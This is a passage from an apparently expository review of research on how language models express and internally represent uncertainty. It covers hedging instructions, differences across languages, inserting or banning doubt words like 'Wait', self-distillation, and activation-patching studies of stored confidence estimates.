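The evidence that these features encode doubt is stronger than the evidence for Ji and colleagues' direction, because the features respond to whether a story leaves more than one possibility open. However, the stories test only the doubt that arises when the text doesn't settle a question, not the doubt that arises when a model only partly recalls a fact. The researchers also strengthened the features only in cases they already knew to be errors, so anyone using the method in practice would need another way to tell when doubt is justified.

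### Instructions and training

If models sound certain by default, asking them to hedge could bring out doubt that a plain question does not. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They trained a small network on human ratings to score how confident each answer's wording sounded, counted refusals as zero confidence, and checked how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

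With a plain question, the AUROC was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.51 for Qwen3-235B. Adding an instruction to hedge if unsure raised these to 0.82 and 0.70, but hardly helped GPT-5, which went from 0.50 to 0.53. The instruction made the first two models' wording much more informative without changing what they knew, so an answer with no hedge is weak evidence that a model has no internal sign of a problem.

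Further training can have a similar effect without the instruction. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences whose degree of hedging matched the semantic entropy of its own answers to 200 SimpleQA questions. On NQ-Open, which was not used in training, the AUROC of the model's wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, about the same as that of semantic entropy.

Tao and colleagues' human ratings also provide a check on judges like the one Ji and colleagues used. OpenAI models scoring answers with a decisiveness prompt were typically off from the human ratings by 17 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. The small network was typically off by 7, but it had the advantage of training on ratings from the same survey. The ratings are averages over people who disagree, and Tao and colleagues note that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

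Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, tends to make models sound more certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfident wording to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, and reports that the people who rate answers are biased against uncertain text. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions from three model families on three reasoning benchmarks and finds that tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

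Confidence ratings show the same pattern. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probability they gave to their chosen answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. It was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference just missed statistical significance. But the tuned models' stated confidence was further from their accuracy, with an average calibration error of 0.287, against 0.191 for the base models.

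Comparing averages can hide how weak this link is. Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and probability within each combination of task, model and prompt, and the averages correlated at 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because the tuned models had higher values on both measures. The correlation was −0.005 among the tuned models alone and 0.26 among the base models.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 for nearly every answer, the ratings can't distinguish answers to which it assigns very different probabilities. When the ratings covered a wider range, they correlated more strongly with the probabilities but also differed from them more. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the probabilities.

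### The language of the question

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and had people rate the strength of the markers in GPT-4o's answers. In Japanese, 59% of the markers were weak, such as the equivalent of "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English.

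GPT-4o was right about equally often in Japanese (77.1%) and Mandarin (75.8%), so a difference in knowledge can't explain such a large difference in hedging. The difference in hedging follows habits that linguists have documented among speakers of these languages. The prompts may have added to it. Every prompt had five certain and five uncertain example phrases, but crowdworkers recruited separately for each language supplied them.

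Strong wording was also less reliable outside English. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% of those in Mandarin, so someone who had learned from its English answers how far to trust "definitely" would trust the Mandarin equivalent too much. Counting hedges would make GPT-4o seem far more uncertain in Japanese than in Mandarin.

Readers also respond to hedges differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the openings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. People who read both Japanese and English were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Verbal uncertainty depends on the listener, so the same hedge can express more doubt in one language than in another. A judge that scored Japanese answers by English standards would overstate the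 doubt they convey.

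## What happens when the words are inserted, banned or trained away?

Doubt words can change how a model's reasoning continues, but the effect varies from large to almost none, depending on the model and the method. Training on as few as 800 examples can add the words to a model's writing or remove most of them. The experiments in this section change the words and measure the effect on the answers. They don't test whether the words reflect the model's hidden uncertainty.

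### Adding a doubt to a failed solution

Kim and colleagues took solutions that had ended in wrong answers and cut them off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length. They added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then reached the right answer. When the model continued without the phrase, the share that recovered fell to near zero at the 90% cut. By that point the text contains most of a wrong argument, and the model will usually finish it.

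The result fits their theory that doubt can guide later reasoning only once the model has written it down. However, "Wait, is that correct?" also interrupts the argument and prompts a check, and the researchers did not try a neutral phrase that only interrupts, such as "Let's go on to the next part". Its recovery rate would show how much of the 15% depends on the doubt itself. They also used only failed solutions, so the test can't show how often the same phrase would lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

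Kou and colleagues did use a neutral control, though they tested correct steps instead of errors. After each step, they inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," and checked whether the model then changed the value it had just worked out. In the reinforcement-trained OLMo-3, the choice of word made no detectable difference to how often the value changed (−1.2 percentage points for "Wait,", with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0). Yet judge models labelled more continuations as revisions after "Wait,", one by 15.3 points and another by 6.2. The word made the continuation read more like a revision without changing more values. The gap was 36.2 points in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes the word spontaneously.

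Adding "Wait" seems to help when there is a mistake to find. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct errors in their own output. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, corrected 56.7% of errors without help and 90.2% with "Wait" appended, almost the same as its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 (90.8%). Qwen3-14B in its non-reasoning mode rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. Both models could correct most of the errors but often didn't without the added word, so a lack of doubt words in such a model's text doesn't mean that it lacks the information needed to find a mistake.

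Adding "Wait" can also fail if it comes too late. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues inserted it just before Qwen3-14B-Base gave its final answer, and this did not produce effective corrections. In their example, a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, the continuation rejects the first answer and then repeats the opening steps of the same solution word for word.

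In all of these tests, the experimenters decided where the doubt went. The tests show that written doubt can affect later text, but this effect can occur whether or not the activations contained any sign of trouble at that point. The tests therefore don't show that the doubts a model writes unprompted reflect its own state.

Doubt words also make further doubt words more likely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted one "wait" into each of 100 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold. The starting probability may have been tiny, so a second "wait" may still have been unlikely. Still, the words in a trace are not independent signs of doubt, and a count of ten may partly reflect earlier doubt words prompting later ones.

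### Banning the words

Researchers ban a word by setting its score to a large negative number before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the model has to continue with something else. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues banned thirteen words and reported performance drops of 25% for the 32B DeepSeek distillation and 19% for the 14B one. In the revision, they banned nine words and reported a drop of about 10%.

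The revision averages eight attempts at each problem. The first version seems to use a single attempt at each of the 30 AIME24 problems, because its percentages exactly match relative declines from 24 solved problems to 18 and from 21 to 17. If so, the declines amount to six problems and four problems. The smaller drop in the revision could come from the shorter list, less noise, or both.

The models also kept expressing doubt in other words, such as "hold on" and "it's possible that". An example in the first version even contains "Is that correct? Let me check", although "correct" and "check" were both on the list, so the ban apparently let some forms through. A count of the banned words would be close to zero for these traces, however much doubt they express. Any fixed list has this weakness, because training or instructions can discourage particular words just as a ban does. Because models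 can still express doubt under a ban, their scores show how well they do without the banned words, not how well they would do without doubt.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, found almost no loss when they banned 17 words in QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B. They based the list on the most frequent words in QwQ-32B's traces, so it includes "but", "now" and "any" as well as "wait" and "maybe". On three sets of competition problems, score changes ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points, and traces became 13% to 31% shorter. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root and checked its solution under the ban, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times.

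How a model learned to reason may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues also tested three Qwen3 models that had learned from the outputs of stronger models instead of through reinforcement learning. Under the ban, these models lost more than 5 points on AIME24 and more than 12 on AIME25. Kim and colleagues' DeepSeek models had also learned from another model's traces. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on the structure of the traces they learned from. Size could also matter, since all three Qwen3 models were smaller than Qwen3-32B.

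Ding and colleagues found no such loss in the smallest DeepSeek distillation. Banning eight words shortened its responses by 30.6%, while its average score on six sets of mathematics problems went from 43.9 to 44.0. But they limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Without the ban, responses to AIME24 problems averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have reached the limit before giving an answer. The ban reduced the average to 5,694, which probably let more responses finish and could have hidden some harm to the reasoning. Both these results and Kim and colleagues' can be right, because the same doubts may help a model with plenty of tokens left and hurt one close to the limit.

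### Training on traces with and without doubt

Kim and colleagues used training to make substitutes less likely. They started from LIMO, the set of 800 traces full of doubt words, and had a model rewrite each solution as a direct derivation, using the original as a guide. Another model discarded rewrites it judged wrong. The table shows the percentage of AIME24 problems solved after training on each set, as reported in the first version of the paper.

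| | Before training | 800 traces with doubt | 800 rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 80.0 | 73.3 | 23.3 |

All four models did worse after training on correct solutions that expressed no doubt. The revision reports a smaller drop for DeepSeek-32B than the earlier version did, from 80.0 to 43.3. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the drop for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to three problems, and the evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek-32B.

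That comparison may also mix sampling settings. An appendix shows that DeepSeek-32B scored 80.0 before training with favourable sampling settings, but only 50.0 at temperature zero. Kim and colleagues report the higher score for untrained models but always use temperature zero for models trained on LIMO. If they also used it for the model trained on rewritten traces, that model's 43.3 should be compared with 50.0, which is a loss of only two problems. Against the same baseline, LIMO training would have improved DeepSeek-32B instead of slightly harming it.

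Training on traces with doubt greatly improved some models and made others fail completely. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 16.7 to 46.7, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct fell to zero. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the probability each model assigned to "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the LIMO traces before training. These words were improbable but within the range of what the improved models might write, and far outside that range for the models that failed. Length may also be a cause, because both failed models were built for texts of about 4,000 tokens and a trace with 77 "wait"s is probably longer than that.

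In their self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained one copy on 800 correct responses the model had written unaided and another on 800 it had written with a full solution in the prompt. The AIME24 scores average 16 attempts at each problem, so they are much less noisy than single-attempt scores.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
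|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided responses, about 12,000 tokens each | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided responses, about 2,000 tokens each | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the guided responses greatly reduced accuracy even on MATH500, where the model had been getting nine problems in ten right. Training on the unaided responses changed accuracy little, so training itself can't be the cause. But the two sets differ sixfold in length as well as in how much doubt they express, so length may also explain the drop.

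### Self-distillation and penalties

The same paper studies a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from its own new responses throughout training. A "student" copy writes a response to a problem $x$. A "teacher" copy, which also sees a solution $c$, then computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text. Training reduces the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

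Here $y_{<t}$ is the student's text so far, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are the same. Since the teacher has the solution, it should produce fewer doubt words. The difference averaged 0.076 over all frequent tokens, but it was 1.9 times as high for the most common form of "Wait" and up to 6.8 times as high for "Hmm". The method therefore puts extra pressure on doubt words, even though it has no list of words to suppress.

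Self-distillation lowered the AIME24 score of the 7B DeepSeek distillation by about 40% and that of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode by about 12%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0, and increased its use of doubt words. In Qwen3-8B it reduced doubt words while the score stayed largely stable, so some of those words were evidently unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues argue that self-distillation targets doubt words specifically, because each one fell by about 12 occurrences per response on average, while the average word in the vocabulary changed by less than one. This comparison supports their claim less than it seems to, because most words in a vocabulary are rare, and a word that appears once in ten responses can't fall by more than 0.1 per response. A comparison with other common words, such as "so" and "then", would be more informative.

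In chemistry, self-distillation shortened responses, reduced doubt words and improved scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the model is tested on other problems. A model that has practised one type of problem hundreds of times may not need to question its method.

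To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. The smallest training sets harmed performance on new problems the most. How much doubt helps therefore seems to depend on how familiar the problem is, although a small training set can also do harm because the model memorises it.

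A more direct test penalises the words themselves. In reinforcement learning, each token has an "advantage" $A_t$. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely. For the ten words on their list, Kim and colleagues replaced it with

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5)$$

The penalty made every listed word less likely, even in responses with the right answer. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. Kim and colleagues call this causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline, and of their experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the words. But penalizing ten common words in correct responses could disrupt learning regardless of what the words mean. Applying the same penalty to ten equally common neutral words would test that.

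A more selective penalty did not lower the model's score. Ding and colleagues also trained the smallest DeepSeek distillation by reinforcement learning, but half of its practice responses came from a version with the doubt words banned. They doubled the penalty on those words in wrong answers, and gave them no reward in right answers if the version without them had also solved the problem. The average score rose from 43.9 to 47.9, compared with 46.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and responses became 15.4% shorter. The tight limit on length favours this method too, but the result shows that a model can lose some doubt words during training and still improve.

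### How much is due to length?

The guided responses lack the search for the key idea as well as the doubt. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of one colour on a 9×9 board so that none attack each other. In the unaided response, the model considers several counting methods before it notices that the squares of one colour split into two groups. The guided response states the split almost immediately, without showing how to find it. It still contains listed words, since it opens with "Hmm, okay". A model trained on such responses practises stating the key idea but not searching for it.

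The damage could therefore come from less doubt, less searching or less computation, since the model makes another pass through its layers for every token. Wang and colleagues' bans suggest that a modest cut in length does little harm by itself, at least in large models trained by reinforcement learning, but a cut from 12,000 tokens to 2,000 is much larger.

Kim and colleagues tried to restore the doubt by using their prompt that asks the teacher for uncertainty. This helped slightly, but scores still fell substantially. The teacher's responses were still short and it still knew the solution, so we can't tell what caused the drop. A cleaner experiment would replace each expression of doubt in the long, unaided responses with a neutral sentence of the same length and train on the result. If scores then fell as far as they did with the guided responses, the loss of doubt would be the likely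 cause.

For now, the evidence that written doubt helps some models is fairly good, because experiments that insert it, penalise it or train it away all support this. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the largest drops come from the experiments that also changed length the most.

### Comparing counts across models

Within one model, responses with more doubt words are more often wrong. That rule fails when comparing the 7B DeepSeek distillation before and after self-distillation, because the later version writes far fewer doubt words but also solves far fewer AIME24 problems.

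An increase in doubt markers can also accompany lower accuracy. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that ordinary self-distillation increased the density of doubt markers on four benchmarks during training. A variant that also trained the model's attention kept the density stable, with shorter responses and higher accuracy. Differences in set-up may explain why this result differs from Kim and colleagues'. For example, in one version of self-distillation only the teacher uses thinking mode, and Kim and colleagues found that this made the student's responses longer at first. Knowing that a model was trained by self-distillation is therefore not enough to predict whether it will use more or fewer doubt markers.

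A model that writes fewer doubt words after training may be as uncertain internally as before but no longer express it, or it may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues favour the second explanation, because average next-token entropy in the DeepSeek model fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation. But next-token entropy partly reflects wording, and a model that no longer writes "Hmm" or "Alternatively" has fewer points at which its text could branch. In Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, entropy barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099.

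Training can also change how readily a model writes a doubt word and how well the word tracks errors, both at once. Kou and colleagues' test with planted errors makes it possible to separate the two. Let $H$ be the share of solution beginnings with an error after which the model writes "wait", and $F$ the share without one. If $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, signal detection theory defines

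$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is higher when "wait" distinguishes errors from correct steps more clearly. The criterion $c$ is lower when the model writes the word more readily in general. For OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, the published rates of 47.1% and 19.9% give $d' = 0.77$ and $c = 0.46$. The rates after reinforcement learning, 73.7% and 25.4%, give $d' = 1.30$ and $c = 0.01$. So "wait" became a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote it more readily. Two models with the same count of "wait" could differ in both sensitivity and criterion.

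To compare models by their doubt words, researchers could first give each model the same partial solutions, some with planted errors, and estimate both values. This would calibrate the words only for the kind of error tested, and researchers would need to repeat the test after further training.

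## Does uncertainty that is never spoken still affect the model?

Unspoken uncertainty does affect the model, at least for short factual answers. Once a model has answered a question, its activations contain an estimate of how good the answer is, and that estimate affects what the model writes next even if the text never expresses it. Kim and colleagues built their theory of reasoning on the opposite claim, that doubt has no effect until the model puts it into words. That claim is too strong as stated, but a weaker version still looks right.

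### The argument that unspoken doubt is inert

Kim and colleagues argue that a model's internal assessment of its reasoning at step $t$ of a trace, $Z_t$, can influence later reasoning only if the model makes it explicit in the trace, because the model generates each token conditioned on the tokens before it. In the first version of their paper, they call a $Z_t$ that stays latent "informationally inert".

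They express the benefit of words as an inequality. Let $Y$ be the answer and $s_{t-1}$ the text so far. The conditional mutual information $I(Y; Z_t \mid s_{t-1})$ is the average amount by which learning $Z_t$ would reduce the entropy of $Y$ for someone who already knows the text. If it is greater than zero, then

$$H(Y \mid s_{t-1}, Z_t) < H(Y \mid s_{t-1})$$

The inequality follows from the definition of mutual information. The substantial claim is the condition that $Z_t$ contains information about the answer that the text does not.

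On this account, doubt matters most after the reasoning has gone wrong. Kim and colleagues assume that ordinary steps, such as calculations, stop providing information about the answer at that point unless an obvious error appears. Doubt can arise without an obvious error, so it can help when nothing in the text looks wrong.

### A bound on how long doubt takes

They also prove that occasional doubts are enough to make the model certain eventually. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the answer after step $t$, $\eta$ a target level of entropy, and $\tau$ the first step at which the entropy is at or below the target. Until then, the model writes a doubt word at each step with probability at least $\rho$, and each doubt lowers the entropy by at least $\delta$. The expected number of steps is then supposed to satisfy

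$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

Before the target, the entropy falls by at least $\rho\delta$ per step on average, so its expected fall over $\tau$ steps is at least $\rho\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The proof takes this fall to be at most $\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta$, and dividing by $\rho\delta$ gives the bound.

Suppose a model starts with four equally likely answers, an entropy of 2 bits, and the target is 0.1 bits. If the model expresses doubt at one step in twenty and each expression of doubt removes 0.2 bits, the formula gives $(2 - 0.1)/(0.05 \times 0.2) = 190$ steps.

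That figure is slightly too low. Nine doubts leave 0.2 bits, which is above the target, so the model needs a tenth doubt. With one doubt every 20 steps on average, ten doubts take 200 steps. The proof omits the case where the last doubt takes the entropy below the target, which makes the total fall larger than $\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta$. Entropy can't be negative, so the total fall is at most $\mathbb{E}[H_0]$, and $\mathbb{E}[H_0]/(\rho\delta)$, here 200, is a correct bound.

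The error is easy to repair. A bigger problem is that the proposition assumes that doubt helps. Its proof would also work for any event that lowers the entropy by $\delta$, such as a calculation or a recalled fact, so it gives no reason to think that doubt is special. To argue that it is, Kim and colleagues rely on their experiments with inserted doubts.

The proof also assumes that entropy never rises, although a useful doubt may well raise it. In the lighthouse example, faulty reasoning shifted too much probability to 1874. If the question "But was he the first keeper?" undid that shift, the probability of the right year, 1847, would rise from 0.05 back to 0.3, and entropy would also rise, from 0.57 to 1.30 bits.

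Finally, a model can have low entropy and still be wrong, as in silent divergence. If its entropy is already below $\eta$, then $\tau$ is zero and the problem counts as solved under the proposition. Kim and colleagues prove that a model's errors can disappear only if the entropy goes to zero, which makes low entropy necessary for success but not sufficient.

### Information that the text already determines

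The condition in the inequality is also hard to satisfy. A model's weights are fixed while it writes, so the same text always produces the same activations. Anyone who knew the text and the weights could compute $Z_t$ exactly and would learn nothing new from it, so $I(Y; Z_t \mid s_{t-1})$ is zero.

In Shannon's sense, a model's assessment adds no information about the right answer, whether or not the model states it. The software draws each token using a random number unrelated to the right answer, so a reasoning trace contains no information about that answer beyond what the question and the weights already determined. (The trace does contain information about which answer the model will give, because the later text depends on the words drawn.) By this standard, working through a long multiplication would be as useless as expressing doubt, so Shannon information is the wrong measure of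 what reasoning achieves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a more suitable one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure how much a particular kind of reader can get out of a message:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability) that any of these methods achieves with access to $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. For example, if a text says that a keeper retired in 1904 after thirty years' service, a reader who can subtract can work out that the keeper started in 1874, but a reader who can only copy numbers can't give that year until someone writes it down. Computation can therefore create usable information,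 but not Shannon information.

Kim and colleagues' claim makes more sense if it means that later parts of the computation can't use an assessment until the model has written it down. Whether this is true depends on how the network passes information along and on what models have learned to do with that information.

Qian and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a model's activations and the right answer during reasoning. The estimates had sharp peaks, often at tokens such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Kim and colleagues cite this work in support of their view and interpret a peak as the moment when an existing assessment becomes active. However, the estimates come from activations, so a peak can't show whether later computation needed the word.

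### How an unspoken assessment can reach later text

Attention uses activations from earlier positions, so a later position can use an assessment computed at an earlier one even if no token expresses it. The premise that a model conditions only on tokens is therefore true of its inputs and outputs, but not of its internal computation.

This route is limited because attention in each layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, numbered 0 to 61. An assessment that forms at layer 25 can reach only layers 26 to 61 at later positions, and one that forms at layer 60 can reach only layer 61. An assessment that forms at layer 61 can influence later text only through the next token the model draws.

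A written doubt enters the network again at the first layer, so every layer can work on its consequences. This helps most when the assessment takes many layers to compute. But an assessment can also affect what the model does without being written down. For instance, it could make the model more likely to try a second method without commenting on the first.

### A confidence estimate stored after the answer

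In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model forms such an assessment early enough for later positions to use it. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and an instruction to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then gave its rating.

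If the model computes its confidence only on request, the relevant activations should appear only after the instruction. If it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, they should already be present at the line break. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the instruction that follows.

The researchers first steered the model using a direction for confidence. They computed this direction by taking the average activation for 25 answers with very high ratings and subtracting the average for 25 with very low ratings. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. A check with GPT-4o-mini found no hedges in the answers, so hedging in the text can't explain the direction either.

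Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the estimate forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token.

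For the patching test, the researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the answer's content from the model's input. The model's confidence ratings dropped to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. In a related test, replacing the activation at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

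These results leave open whether the line break stores confidence or just a copy of the answer, from which the model could work out its confidence later. To find out, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the activation from a question with a low one, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the general disruption of swapping. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so the inserted activation must have carried something about confidence from the other question.

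Finally, they traced the route by stopping some positions from attending to others. The table shows how often this changed the rating in the ten-class prompt.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon can't read the question or answer | About 10% |
| Final colon can't read the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| No later token can read the line break | 20% |
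| No later token can read the last token of the answer | 50% |
| Same, but the line break still can | 20% |
| No later token can read any of the answer | 70% |
| Same, but the line break still can | 40% |

Letting only the line break read the answer prevented 30 points of the disruption in both cases, so the line break passes information on. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the researchers could also see the two stages separately. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final colon from reading the line break changed about 21%, mostly around layers 30 to 36.

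Kumaran and colleagues conclude that retrieving a stored estimate is the dominant way the model produces its rating, though not the only one. The evidence that retrieval contributes is strong, because five kinds of intervention support it. Calling it dominant is harder to justify, because restoring the line break recovers only a quarter of the lost confidence. The ten-class prompt also has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon. The model could evaluate the answer at some of these tokens after reading the instruction, and blocking only the final colon would not reveal that.

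The estimate may also be less spontaneous than it seems. The prompt begins with a notice that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The request for a rating comes later, but this opening could already lead the model to evaluate the answer.

### More than the probability of the answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored estimate only repeats how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10.0% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the layer-40 activation at the line break explained a further 38.0%.

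The estimate therefore contains much information that the token probabilities don't, but it isn't more accurate. The average log probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the ratings. Layer 40 also comes well after the layers where steering at the line break worked best, so the 38.0% measures what a probe can find in the activation, and the model may use only some of it.

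The researchers interpret the result using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the decision. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, so the evaluation can conflict with the decision. The extra variance and the lack of any effect just before the answer favour the second-order account.

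### Deciding whether to answer

Ratings are a special case because the model eventually has to state its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision that models make without writing anything first. The researchers gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. The models had to reply with a single digit, so they could not write out their reasoning or hedge.

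In the first round, the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and rescaled it to match accuracy. In the second, they added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

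In another round, the researchers told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if that confidence was above a given threshold. The threshold and the model's confidence from the first round had similar effects on whether it answered. But the model was very cautious, and with a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time even when its measured confidence was 80%.

Researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

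This is a large effect, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers built it by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining (0.64 versus 0.12 on average) with questions where the two were close (0.29 versus 0.27). The direction could therefore partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, the abstain option, and adding or subtracting that tendency would change the abstention rate regardless of the model's confidence.

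The analysis of how steering worked has the same weakness. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But the model abstains when option 5 is more probable than every real answer, so this shift is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

In the other study, however, steering just before the answer had no effect on ratings. The two experiments used different prompts and tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they may concern two different signals. In support of this, confidence ratings and answer probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. This held for all four models. Deciding whether to answer seems to depend on more than the probability of the answer, though this part of the evidence is correlational.

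### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the estimate at the line break also helps a model find mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer with "Y" or "N", and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling can't explain the improvement.

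A probe on the line-break activation predicted whether the model would accept or reject a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities reached 0.715. The line break comes before the instruction to judge the answer, so the activations already contained much of the verdict when the model read that instruction.

The researchers then repeated the patching test. They measured error detection by the sensitivity $d'$. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89:

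$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} \approx 74\%$$

Yet replacing only the line-break activation with an average did not affect error detection. The last token of the answer also seems to carry the same information as the line break, because replacing both activations in the middle layers impaired detection more than replacing that token's activation alone. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.31 when both were replaced and 0.82 when only the last answer token's activation was replaced.

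The 74% may also overstate the role of confidence. Restoring the line break could give the model back some information about what the answer was, and the model could then use that information to judge the answer. Swapping activations between questions, as in the study of ratings, would help separate the effect of confidence from the effect of this information.

The line-break activation also contained some information about which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outward signs were no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.614 is low, but the result was clearer for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, with 0.774 for the probe and 0.568 for the outward signs.

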